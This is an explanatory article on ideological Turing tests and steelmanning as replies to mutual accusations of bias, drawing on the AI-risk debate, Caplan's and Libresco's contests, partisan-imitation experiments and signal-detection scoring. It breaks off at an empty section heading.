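# Ideological Turing tests and steelmanning as answers to mutual accusations of bias

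## Accusations of bias and the two exercises offered in reply

A bias accusation explains an opponent's view by a fault in their thinking or an interest they have, rather than by their reasons for holding it. The debate over whether advanced AI endangers humanity has produced many such accusations. When both sides of a dispute make them, people recommend two exercises as a check. An ideological Turing test tests whether someone can state an opposing view so well that the people who hold it take them for one of their own. Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument that you can build, even if your opponent never gave it. Its opposite is attacking a straw man, a weakened or distorted version that is easy to refute.

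That debate has two broad camps. The concerned think advanced AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe for humanity. The skeptics think the risk is very small or the case for it is weak. Views vary within each camp, but accusations of bias usually target a whole camp.

Estimates among the concerned differ in size and also in what they are estimates of. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, says more than 10% within a decade. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives maybe 20% for a single year, but for a wider class of events, in which AI misalignment stops people from going about normal life because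 they are dead or enslaved or because a major war has begun. Both of these last figures come from Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

The skeptics' reasons vary more. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue posted on the web forum LessWrong, sorts skeptics into those who think superintelligence is not coming, those who think it could not take over, those who think it would not want to, and those who expect researchers to solve the problem in time. A fifth group would welcome an AI takeover, but its members are hardly skeptics in the sense used here. The catalogue also cites a British poll in which 61% of respondents who put the risk below 1% gave as a reason that civilization would be destroyed before AI got that far, so someone can consider this risk low and still be very pessimistic about the future.

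Published skeptics differ just as much. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, rejects near-term extinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) but says AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to matter as electricity and the internet did, and object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The investor Marc Andreessen expects great things of AI and thinks the pessimists are the problem.

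### What each camp says about the other

Some critics charge that people concerned about AI risk are drawn to stories about the end of the world, or like the part such stories give them. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compares them with Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York who told the English in 1014, after years of Viking raids, that the world was nearing its end. The LessWrong catalogue lists blunter charges, such as that people invent AI doom to fill a need for something like a god or a devil, or to make themselves and their technology feel more significant.

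The other family of accusations is about money. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), holds that when AI insiders warn of extinction they mean that "their own work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment." Philip Ball similarly argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that executives grow rich while the public is distracted. Andreessen, as Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable*, divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists. The opportunists, in his account, are chief executives who want regulation because it would shut out their competitors. Critics also say that alignment researchers need a danger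 in order to get grants.

One of these charges is that people talk up extinction to attract investors, which they could do without believing the danger is real. The other is that a taste for apocalypse makes people believe in the danger too easily. Evidence for one charge would often count against the other. Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited researchers in the field, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. His departure is evidence against the first charge, at least in his case, but is consistent with the second.

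People concerned about AI risk have their own explanations for why others are skeptical. They say that some skeptics have a reason not to look hard at AI's dangers, because their salary, shares or reputation depends on AI going ahead. Others, they say, are thinking wishfully, or assume that the future will resemble the present because it always has. In online discussions, people have attributed the dismissals of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent skeptic, to motivated reasoning and to a feeling that his opponents rank below him.

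The most fully argued example is Alexander's quarrel with Pinker in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander accuses Pinker of assuming, at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models, that AI would not get much smarter. In 2022, for instance, GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures. By his account, Pinker guessed they would not, and GPT-4 then overcame them. After reviewing this record, Alexander writes, "at this point I feel like you're just being stubborn."

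That passage's claim about Pinker's record is separate from its diagnosis of his temperament. If his predictions failed, they count against his view whatever his temperament, and a stubborn man might still be right about the next generation. The same goes for Seymour's charge, since a danger can be real and also good for business. Motive matters mainly when one side is asking for trust. Outsiders cannot see what happens inside an AI company, so they have to decide how far to believe the people who work there, and it is reasonable to ask what those people gain.

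Some participants have applied the explanation to themselves or refused to use it against others. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton thinks the split between optimists and pessimists is a matter of disposition, and he attributes his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed." In the piece that tells readers not to fear extinction by 2030, Marcus defends Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Opponents responded by calling Coxon a Democratic operative, and Marcus thinks they had no real evidence for this. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends a moderate skepticism and says it would be wrong to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans, partly because many of them are well informed.

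### Why the charge of bias stalls a debate

Psychologists have studied how people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words like "tendency." On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

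Stanford students might be right about the average American, so the researchers repeated the survey with 30 students from the next year's class, who compared themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller but remained (5.05 against 5.85), and this time the group as a whole could not have been right. A third survey found the same pattern among 76 travelers at San Francisco airport, who were older and a less select group.

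The second survey also gave evidence that vanity is not the whole explanation. The researchers had added three failings that people can hardly help noticing in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take. Students rated themselves no better than their classmates on these, and if anything slightly worse. People seem to deny the biases they cannot see at work in themselves, a category that includes most biases.

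Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves to two sources. The first is naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. People who hold this conviction attribute disagreement to something about the person who disagrees. The second is an illusion about introspection. People look inward for bias, find none, and take this as proof that they are unbiased. They judge others by general theories of how people behave, and give little weight to others' assurances that they have looked inward too. So "I have examined my motives and they are sound" is a sincere reply to an accusation of bias, but it is almost useless as an answer.

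One of the studies they describe resembles the AI debate. Stanford undergraduates gave their opinions on ten issues, including capital punishment and abortion. Each then read another student's anonymous answers and judged how far both sets of opinions rested on good reasons and how far on biases. The more a participant disagreed with the other student, the less he attributed the other's views to good reasons relative to biases. This was mostly because participants who disagreed more were much less willing to credit the other student with good reasons (a correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). They were only slightly more willing to infer bias (0.18). These are correlations among students at one university, and the participants themselves rated how much they disagreed. Still, they suggest that the main problem is failing to see an opponent's reasons, which an exercise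 in stating those reasons might correct.

People also judge the effects of group membership in their own favor. In another study from the 2004 article, varsity and intramural athletes, white and minority students, and Arab and Jewish students each judged how belonging to their own group or the opposite one affects a person's reasoning on an issue that divides them. They consistently thought that membership in their own group enlightened people more and biased them less. Employment at an AI company can likewise be seen as a source of bias or of insight, and knowing that someone works there doesn't settle which it is. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, whereas people worried about AI tend to treat an insider's alarm as based on firsthand knowledge.

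People are also quick to allege bias because they overestimate what their opponents know. *Political polarization*, a 2023 study, found that partisans overestimate how well their opponents know the news stories that the partisans' own outlets have carried. Someone who assumes that the other side has the same facts can't attribute the disagreement to ignorance, which leaves laziness, self-interest, ideology or malice. If this carries over to AI, a researcher who has spent ten years with the arguments for concern will tend to assume that a critic has read them and is willfully rejecting them. A skeptic may likewise assume that the researcher knows the history of failed technological predictions and is ignoring it.

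*When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (Kennedy and Pronin, 2008) reports experiments on how accusations of bias affect disagreements. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes their design, which had three steps. Participants first read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers had given her a moderate or an extreme position. Next, participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about, and whose psychological profile described him as either prone to bias or fairly objective. Nearly everyone preferred cooperation to conflict, but those with the biased senator leaned more toward competitive tactics, such as attacking his credibility, and less toward listening and trying to understand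 each point. In the last step, participants judged an opponent who used competitive tactics to be more biased and less reasonable than one who cooperated, and were more willing to respond aggressively.

Kennedy and Pronin call the result a "bias-perception conflict spiral." Because the researchers assigned the senator's profile, the second step is evidence that perceiving bias causes the hostile response rather than merely accompanying it. However, participants only said what they would do about an imagined senator, which differs from a public quarrel that runs for years. Alexander's letter roughly follows the pattern of the spiral. He had first challenged Pinker to a live debate, which Pinker declined, saying that debates are a poor way to seek truth. Alexander agreed, and explained that he had wanted the debate because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonorable.

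### Krugman's claim and Caplan's test

The ideological Turing test came out of an accusation of bias in another field. The economist Paul Krugman, a liberal, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. He said that a fierce opponent of Keynesian economics, the school that favors government spending to end a slump, would not get a Keynesian argument remotely right if asked to explain it. His reason was that liberals are open-minded and pay attention, while conservatives are dogmatic.

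Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, answered Krugman on the blog Econlib in June 2011. He thought Krugman's claim was self-congratulatory and probably false, at least among people with doctorates from the leading social science programs. He argued that nobody earns such a doctorate in economics without learning Keynesian theory and the standard arguments about market failure, whereas a student can easily earn one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. But he thought Krugman had identified something measurable. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner could tell it from a human being. Caplan proposed a similar test for political opinions, in which a person tries to pass as someone who holds the opposing view, and held that passing is "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom."

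In his rough design, Caplan would enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who held doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He also insisted on comparing scholars with scholars, entertainers with entertainers, and people from the same field, since an economist's ignorance of political philosophy would show very little.

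Krugman had asserted that his side understood the other, and Caplan could have asserted the reverse with as much conviction and as little effect. The offer instead left the verdict to a vote by the other side. This works only if the opponent's view is stated fairly to begin with, but according to a commenter on the post, Caplan had cut the words "In my experience with these things" from the front of Krugman's claim, which made an impression about some conservatives look like a rule about all of them.

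Steelmanning has a similar motivation but works differently, as Multicore notes in *Ideological Turing Tests*, an entry on LessWrong. The critic doesn't pose as a believer or face a vote, but has to choose the strongest version of the opposing view to criticize. A straw man of Pinker's position would be that AI has stopped improving, which each new model refutes. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A critic steelmanning him might add that even a system that reasons far better than any person would have to run slow physical experiments before it could do anything catastrophic, and people would have time to notice. GPT-4's success with the trophies doesn't answer that argument.

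## How an ideological Turing test is run and scored

Caplan left the logistics of his chat room to others, who have run ideological Turing tests in different ways, mostly without live questioning. Leah Libresco, a religion blogger who was an atheist when she began and later became a Catholic, held contests in 2011, 2012 and 2013 in which atheists and Christians answered written questions twice, once as themselves and once as the other side. Psychologists have collected short texts from hundreds of strangers online and paid other strangers to judge them.

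### Getting the statements written

An organizer starts by choosing a view and finding people who hold it and people who reject it. Usually the organizer has only their word for what they believe. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) studied British disputes over veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. They recruited people whose profiles on a survey website stated a position, and asked them about it again at the start. Some people fit neither side. Patheos' *Answer Key* (2013) for Libresco's third contest lists six Christians, five atheists and one "ambiguous" contestant, who grew up evangelical and now sees herself as a cultural Christian and an agnostic. With only twelve contestants, the results depend noticeably on where the organizer puts her.

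Volunteers also differ from the camps they come from. One of Libresco's atheists had converted to Catholicism in high school and left it two years later, and could write the Christian answers partly from memory. That person's success would reveal little about atheists in general. A study of whole camps needs larger samples and needs to assign roles at random, or the impostors will mostly be people who are already comfortable with the other side's arguments. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study that randomly assigned 902 American partisans to write as a Democrat or as a Republican, so about half were impostors. For the test in LessWrong's *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!*, the organizer flipped a coin to decide whether each entry would be genuine or fake.

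Some prompts require writers to play a part, while others only ask them to report someone else's likely reasons. The partisans had to continue the sentence "I'm a REPUBLICAN because…" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because…" for at least 100 words. Brand and colleagues told participants to imagine chatting with, for instance, a vegan, and to write down three reasons that person might give. They avoided asking for three *good* reasons because they wanted to measure whether people could take another's perspective, not how well they could argue.

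Brand and colleagues had to rewrite the reports as sincere-sounding statements before anyone judged them. They changed "they might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles" and cut insults. When one participant wrote that vaccine refusers were idiots who thought they would become magnetic, the judges read only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The editing kept judges from identifying opponents by their pronouns or insults, but it also helped participants who had not tried to sound like believers. Caricatured beliefs stayed in the statements, and judges could still reject them.

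Libresco's 2011 test was a questionnaire. Its fifteen contestants answered four questions about atheism and four about Christianity, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013), Libresco admits that her first questions for atheists were boring and their answers easy to guess, which helped the Christians. The next year she asked stranger questions and got more varied answers, and several atheists accused each other of being fakes or simply wrong. Good questions have answers that follow from the view but that outsiders rarely hear.

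Organizers also have to decide whether impostors may invent biographical details. One reader of the contests was most convinced by an entry containing the phrase "and when I was in seminary," because he didn't expect an atheist to dare to pose as a priest. The writer was a Christian. Commenters disagreed over whether future contests should forbid such inventions. Some thought that pretending to be a priest was a different task from explaining Christianity, while others thought that imagining a persona in detail was exactly the task. Forbidding such details also makes the test harder for contestants who sincerely hold the view. A Catholic contestant, writing on Patheos, found it very hard to answer questions about subjects so important to her without her usual examples and language.

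### Choosing judges and putting the question to them

Normally, only the votes of people who hold the view count. Libresco writes in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (Patheos, 2012) that she left out Christians' votes when picking the winners of an atheist round, and atheists' votes in a Christian round, although she found them interesting to look at. A comment by the economist David Friedman under Caplan's original Econlib post illustrates why. In 1964, as a Harvard undergraduate, Friedman defended the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater to a friendly stranger who had plainly never heard the arguments. Because Friedman made sense, the stranger took him for an impostor and tentatively asked at the end whether he was joking.

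A blogger who runs a test therefore needs readers in both camps. In *Intellectual Turing Test* (2016), ozymandias announced a contest on social justice politics because the blog's readers included a good balance of supporters and critics. The blog usually banned neoreactionaries, who reject democracy and equality, but ozymandias lifted the ban so that they could enter. Judges also get tired. In 2012 Libresco gave every entry its own survey, and the number of votes dropped sharply from the early entries to the late ones. A single survey for all entries would have shown how accurate each judge was, but fewer people would have started it. The psychologists gave every judge in a study the same number of items. Each judge read 16 statements in the partisan study and 60 short arguments in the British study, where ten judges from either side rated each argument.

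Judges can be asked different kinds of questions. The partisan study asked whether each statement was real or fake. Libresco offered four answers, ranging from confident that the writer was an atheist to confident that the writer was a Christian. The LessWrong contest asked for a probability. Brand and colleagues asked judges to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each statement as a reason for or against the position, without mentioning fakery or revealing which side the writer was on.

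After each guess, the judges in the partisan study also rated how strongly the writer seemed to identify with each party. An impostor who plays it safe by writing as a very moderate Democrat, almost a Republican, might pass as real but would score low on identification with the Democrats.

A bonus for convincing readers makes impostors less likely to fail for lack of effort. In the partisan study, writers earned one if they convinced a majority of readers, and readers could earn up to $4 for correct guesses. But truthful writers could earn the bonus too, which gave them a reason to write what they thought a typical party member would write. Brand and colleagues instead paid everyone a flat £1.75 for about ten minutes' work.

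### Live questions, known authors and the "complete and honest" test

Caplan wanted an hour of live questions. A reader of Experimental History argued in a comment that anyone can write "I am a Republican," that writing a paragraph is not so different, and that it takes follow-up questions to find out whether a writer can explain why he believes something and how he responds to the evidence against it. The psychologists agreed that interaction might expose more fakers, but added that people might not know what to ask, or that everyone might start to look suspicious under questioning. Libresco hoped to replace her essays with chat logs. One of Caplan's commenters noted that the obstacle to his version was persuading a dozen academics to sit through an examination that might embarrass them.

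Live questions also test knowledge that has little to do with arguments. In Bet On It's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan says he doesn't follow the news, so any slightly obscure question about current events or personalities would expose him, and a question about sports would do so even more easily. He also doubts that he could imitate a political mood, though he thinks he can construct the arguments. Failing a question about a politician's scandal would reflect his reading habits.

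Some people have tried the exercise under their own names. Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* describes how Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to write as a liberal defending liberal beliefs. The physicist Sean Carroll, who writes that blog, thought Somin did fairly well. But Somin admitted that his liberal sometimes seemed more interested in disputing libertarianism than in making a case for liberalism, which is a sign of someone who knows a view mainly from arguing against it. In 2013, Alexander wrote a long statement of neoreactionary philosophy and said at the top that he rejects it. One reader reported forgetting this while reading and being startled at the end.

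Judges who know who wrote a statement can't be fooled about its author, but they can still assess whether the account is right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted by Brand and colleagues, advises critics to restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." An opponent can point out exactly where an account goes wrong so that the author can fix it, while a crowd that votes "fake" gives no such help. However, the opponent also knows who is speaking, and may approve out of courtesy or find fault out of dislike.

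*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a much more demanding test. To pass, an impostor must fool observers without leaving out relevant information, using other rhetorical tricks, or making the other side look irrational. He must keep this up through very long debates with experts who question him closely. He must also answer, in character, every argument he would himself use against the view he is defending.

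The post concludes that nobody can pass this test while holding a knockdown argument against the view. The rules require the test-taker to answer that argument in character without looking irrational to experts, and a knockdown argument has no such answer. Someone who passes might still disagree because he starts from different assumptions, but he can't have a knockdown argument for those assumptions either, since he would have to answer that too. So anyone who passes has to admit that the other side is rational from some perspective.

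A commenter replied that this changes the test, which Caplan meant to check only understanding. If the holders of a view would give it up on hearing what the impostor knows, he can't pass even if he understands them perfectly, because there is no good answer for him to give. The reply seems right, so a failure on the stricter test might be the fault of the impostor or of the view, and both camps in the AI debate would be tempted to blame the view.

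### Scoring the judges' guesses

The simplest score is the share of judges who take an impostor for a real holder, and the simplest pass criterion is a majority. In 2011 Libresco tried a stricter one. She gave an entry in the Christian round no points for each vote of "atheist," one for "lean atheist," two for "lean Christian" and three for "Christian," and called the entry definitively Christian if its average was above two. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012) gives the results from 93 Christian judges. Only two of the fifteen entries reached the mark. Libresco's own, written while she was an atheist, convinced 78% of the judges. A real Christian named Kat convinced 76% but took first place, because more judges were sure about her. The other seven real Christians fell short, which makes the mark a poor test of an impostor. By a simple majority, seven of the eight real Christians would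 have passed, and three of the six atheists. (One entrant called himself both, so these counts leave him out.)

What fooling a majority of judges shows depends on the test's design. A judge who guesses at random between "real" and "fake" is fooled half the time. In Caplan's chat room, voters had to pick one impostor out of six people, so a random vote would find him only one time in six. If 40% of them picked Caplan, he would have fooled 60%, but they would still have identified him at more than twice the rate of chance.

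Groups of judges also differ in how readily they believe people. In the 2013 test, according to Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), only six of the eleven entries in the atheist round convinced more than half of the atheist judges, while all but three entries in the Christian round convinced more than half of the Christians. A Christian who convinces 45% of a suspicious group may therefore have done better than an atheist who convinces 55% of a trusting one. To compare them, the organizer has to know how often each group believes people who really hold the view.

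Psychologists use a measure from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which takes both rates into account:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real statements that judges call real, and F is the share of impostors' statements that they call real. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

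The formula comes from a simple model of the judge. Each statement gives the judge some impression of sincerity. The impressions from real statements follow a bell curve centered on R, those from impostors' statements follow one centered on I, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The judge answers "real" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off k. H is the share of the real curve above k, so z(H) = R − k. Likewise, z(F) = I − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves R − I, the distance between the centers of the two curves. A trusting judge and a suspicious judge who are equally good at telling the statements apart will therefore have different H and F but the same d′.

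Some invented results show how it behaves.

| Real statements judged real (H) | Impostors' statements judged real (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The impostors fooled 60% of judges in each of the top three rows, but that is a good result only where real holders did about as well. The judges could hardly tell the groups apart when H was 0.62 and could do so fairly easily when it was 0.90. The top and bottom rows have the same ten-point gap between H and F, but d′ is more than twice as large in the bottom row, because a gap of that size takes a larger difference in impressions when nearly everyone already says "real." A d′ of zero means the judges did no better than chance, and a negative d′ means impostors seemed more genuine than real holders.

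Libresco's 2011 figures can be roughly scored this way. The eight real Christians convinced 58.5% of the Christian judges on average, and the six atheist impostors convinced 49.3%, which gives a d′ of about 0.23. The 85 atheist judges believed the impostors slightly more often than the real Christians (55.2% against 52.9%), for a d′ of about −0.06. So the Christian judges had a little ability to spot impostors and the atheist judges had none, which supports Libresco's decision to count only votes from the side in question. These averages hide wide variation among the impostors, who individually convinced between 23% and 78% of the Christian judges.

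A companion measure, c, describes which way the judges lean. One version is half of z(H) + z(F), which is positive when judges say "real" too often and is about 0.39 for the top row of the table. Judges who guess at random and judges who believe everybody both have a d′ near zero, but their values of c differ.

Chance can easily produce a small positive or negative d′. If judges make 100 guesses about real statements and 100 about impostors' statements, a gap of ten points between H and F will turn up by luck about one time in seven. With 1,000 guesses of each kind, it almost never will. So if an organizer declares a pass whenever the gap is "not significant", recruiting fewer judges makes the test easier to pass. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap still counts as a pass, and then collect enough guesses to measure a gap of that size.

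### Scoring by agreement

Long before Caplan named his test, researchers scored the statements people wrote for their opponents by whether those opponents agreed with them. Econlib describes an experiment that Dawes, Singer and Lemons published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Student "hawks" and "doves" wrote statements that they thought a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks then accepted or rejected the hawk statements, and other doves the dove statements, without having to guess whether the writers were sincere. Both groups rejected more of the statements written by the opposite side.

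Brand and colleagues scored agreement in two ways, both set before they collected data. Under the absolute criterion, an argument passes if a holder of the view answers "agree" or "strongly agree," the top two points on a seven-point scale. Under the relative criterion, an impostor's argument passes if its rating is at least the average that holders gave to arguments by real holders on their own side, rounded to the nearest whole point.

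Only 32% of the arguments vegans wrote against veganism passed the absolute criterion, but 71% passed the relative one. The relative threshold was low because non-vegans rated their own side's arguments only 4.49 on average. That rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree," so an argument that left the judge indifferent passed. Had the average been 4.51, the threshold would have been 5, and some of those arguments would have failed. When non-vegans wrote as vegans, 71% of their arguments passed each criterion, because vegans rated their own side's arguments 6.00 on average, which is exactly "agree."

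The relative criterion is still fairer in principle, since it doesn't require impostors to score higher than a camp's own members. But comparing unrounded averages would use more of the data. The vegans' arguments against veganism averaged 4.46, almost the same as the non-vegans' 4.49.

Agreement is also a weaker test than recognition. Non-vegans agreed slightly more with arguments for veganism (4.55) than with arguments against it. They evidently thought vegans had a point, but no one would infer from this that non-vegans wrote the arguments. A bland reason that nobody disputes will score well on agreement even if it isn't why anyone holds the view. An accurate account of a minority position within a camp will score badly because most of the camp disagrees with it.

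### Where the designs break

The most common fault is asking for a text so short that anyone could write it. Most people who follow politics can list three reasons for leaving the European Union, or fill 100 words with familiar Republican themes. The partisan study's write-up suggests asking for 1,000 words, but notes that real believers might also struggle to stay convincing at that length. If so, H would fall along with F, and the longer text might not separate the groups any better.

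Judges may also not know their own side's best arguments and may rely on surface cues instead. A Catholic won one of Libresco's atheist rounds partly because many atheists thought no Christian could enjoy the webcomic SMBC. In 2013 two Catholics outscored all five real atheists, convincing 74% and 70% of the atheist judges, and Libresco wondered how many votes the winner had gained by mentioning "System 1" and "System 2," psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. Caplan judged the 2011 contest himself and listed the clues he used (Econlib, 2011). He took references to obscure atheist authors as a strong sign of a real atheist. He thought dwelling on the problem of evil, or why a good God would allow suffering, was a strong sign of a fake, because he had rarely heard atheists emphasize it. Even so, he was never more than 80% sure of any answer.

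A low d′ can therefore mean that the impostors were good or that the judges were bad. Judges who rely on cues of this kind also reward style over reasoning. An impostor can pass by mentioning the right names without being able to explain a single argument, or fail by missing the jokes despite knowing the arguments. Asking judges to write down their reasons would help to separate these cases, because it would show whether they voted because of an argument or a reference to a webcomic.

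Many views have no typical holder, so judges can mistake sincere entrants for impostors. The sincere Christians in the 2013 test included a self-described reactionary Catholic from Germany and a Canadian who attended Anglican churches, had a Lutheran confirmation and sometimes called himself a "tentativist." In 2012, real Christians took the top three places in the Christian round with 85% to 88%, according to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners, Turing 2012* (2012). Two other real Christians got 35% and 21%, below the two best atheists, who got 68% and 60%. Libresco wondered whether those two scored low because her Christian readers tended to be conservative. A test on AI risk would have the same problem, since a skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible and one who thinks it will be easy to control might each take the other for an impostor.

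Everybody in these contests knows that impostors are present, so judges look for signs of fakery in honest answers, and honest contestants have a reason to sound typical. A commenter on Libresco's 2013 post argued that real and fake Christians would therefore both do best to write something fairly stereotypical with a few departures from stereotype. The test would then measure whether atheists can talk like Christians who are playing a stereotypical Christian. Someone objected that the real contestants had been told to answer honestly, but a commenter replied that honest contestants can still choose what to say. An atheist can truthfully write that religion set ethics back by centuries, or that he loves C. S. Lewis and finds many religious works sublime, and judges will react very differently to the two.

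As a remedy, the commenter suggested that the organizer ask Christians for their opinions on some topics without mentioning a test, have atheists fake answers on the same topics, and then compare the two sets. The real answers would then be natural, but the judges would still know that some answers were fake, unless the organizer asked them only how much they agreed with the answers, as Brand and colleagues did.

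## What experiments with human test-takers have found

### American partisans writing as each other

Adam Mastroianni, who writes Experimental History, ran the partisan study with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols partly because he distrusted a run of surveys in which Americans misjudged the other party. In those surveys, Democrats underestimated how many Republicans think sexism exists, and Republicans overestimated how many Democrats want open borders. Mastroianni objected that a Democrat who says the average Republican believes something monstrous may only be expressing dislike of Republicans. He also objected that researchers choose the questions and probably pick ones that will turn up large misperceptions, so someone looking for accurate perceptions could fill as many papers with those. Asking people to write freely as a member of the other party avoids much of this, because the writer decides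 what to mention and is likely to lose his bonus if he vents.

In 2019 the researchers recruited the 902 writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, accepting only people who identified with one of the two parties. They threw out a few statements that were unintelligible, copied from the web or written for the wrong prompt. Then 746 other partisans judged a random mix of the remaining real and fake statements from both parties.

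Democrats could not tell real Democrats from Republicans posing as Democrats, and Republicans did no better with statements by supposed Republicans. Their d′, a measure of how well they told real from fake, was close to zero. The 746 readers judged 16 statements each, making nearly 12,000 guesses, about half of them about the reader's own party, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. Readers thought the fake Republicans sounded just as Republican as the real ones, so on average the impostors had neither posed as lukewarm members of the party nor exaggerated its views.

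Readers were also no better at judging statements from their own party than from the other, although a Republican should know more about how Republicans talk. Both groups called too many statements real. Democrats were more suspicious of statements attributed to Republicans, but they doubted the real ones as much as the fakes, so their suspicion didn't make them more accurate. Readers couldn't tell when they were right. They felt surest when they believed a statement, and were as confident about the fakes that fooled them as about the real statements they recognized.

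The writers were no better at judging themselves. On average they correctly predicted what share of readers would believe them, but an individual's prediction was almost unrelated to how that individual did, although the relationship was on the edge of statistical significance among Republicans posing as Democrats. A person's confidence that he could pass as an opponent is therefore little evidence that he could, which is a good reason to run the test.

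Strong partisans did just as well as people with weak party ties, both as writers and as readers. Mastroianni had expected them to do worse, because a person who thinks the other party is mad should find it hard to imitate. Age, race, gender, education and whether people lived among supporters of the other party each changed performance by no more than five percentage points, and most made no difference.

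The fake statements did differ from the real ones in detectable ways. Nichols tried several statistical methods on the statements, and most did no better than the readers. But one, a form of lasso regression, was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A lasso regression starts with many features of the text and keeps only those that help most with the prediction. Nichols later combined it with an early language model and got better results, though they were still far from perfect. Methods like this learn from examples already labeled real or fake, which the readers never had. They may also rely on features that have little to do with politics. One visitor to the blog who tried the task online said he identified a real statement without having to read it all, because it was long, rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote.

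The readers' failure shows that an impostor's 100 words can fool ordinary partisans, but not that impostors and real members write the same things. Mastroianni's explanation is that everybody in America constantly hears about the two parties and knows which one supports abortion rights and which one wants less immigration. If that is right, we can learn little from the result about views that most outsiders have never heard explained.

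The result is also compatible with the surveys. A Republican can know what a typical Democrat would write and still overestimate how many Democrats want open borders, because writing one plausible statement doesn't require knowing how common each opinion is. The data are several years old, and partisan dislike has changed since then, although Mastroianni would be surprised if a new study came out differently.

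### Hawks, doves and exaggeration

In the Vietnam-era study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, people who wrote statements for the opposing side seemed to exaggerate its views. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley, who reports that hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, but also rejected 11 of the 40 written by hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by doves.

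McCauley concludes that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, while hawks showed only a weak tendency to do the same to doves. The evidence is thin even for the doves. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 statements doves wrote for them, but also 11 of the 40 written by their own side. By a simple count of statements, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in four. Without the hawks' own statements for comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 16 rejections to the doves' misunderstanding.

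Dawes and his colleagues offered two explanations for the exaggeration they did find. People may find moderate opinions harder to take in and remember than clear-cut ones, or they may want their opponents to be extreme because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. Caplan points out that a good ideological Turing test reverses the second incentive, since describing your opponents accurately makes your rejection of them more credible. This might be why the partisans in the 2019 study, who could earn a bonus, did not exaggerate, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

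### Brexit, vaccines and veganism

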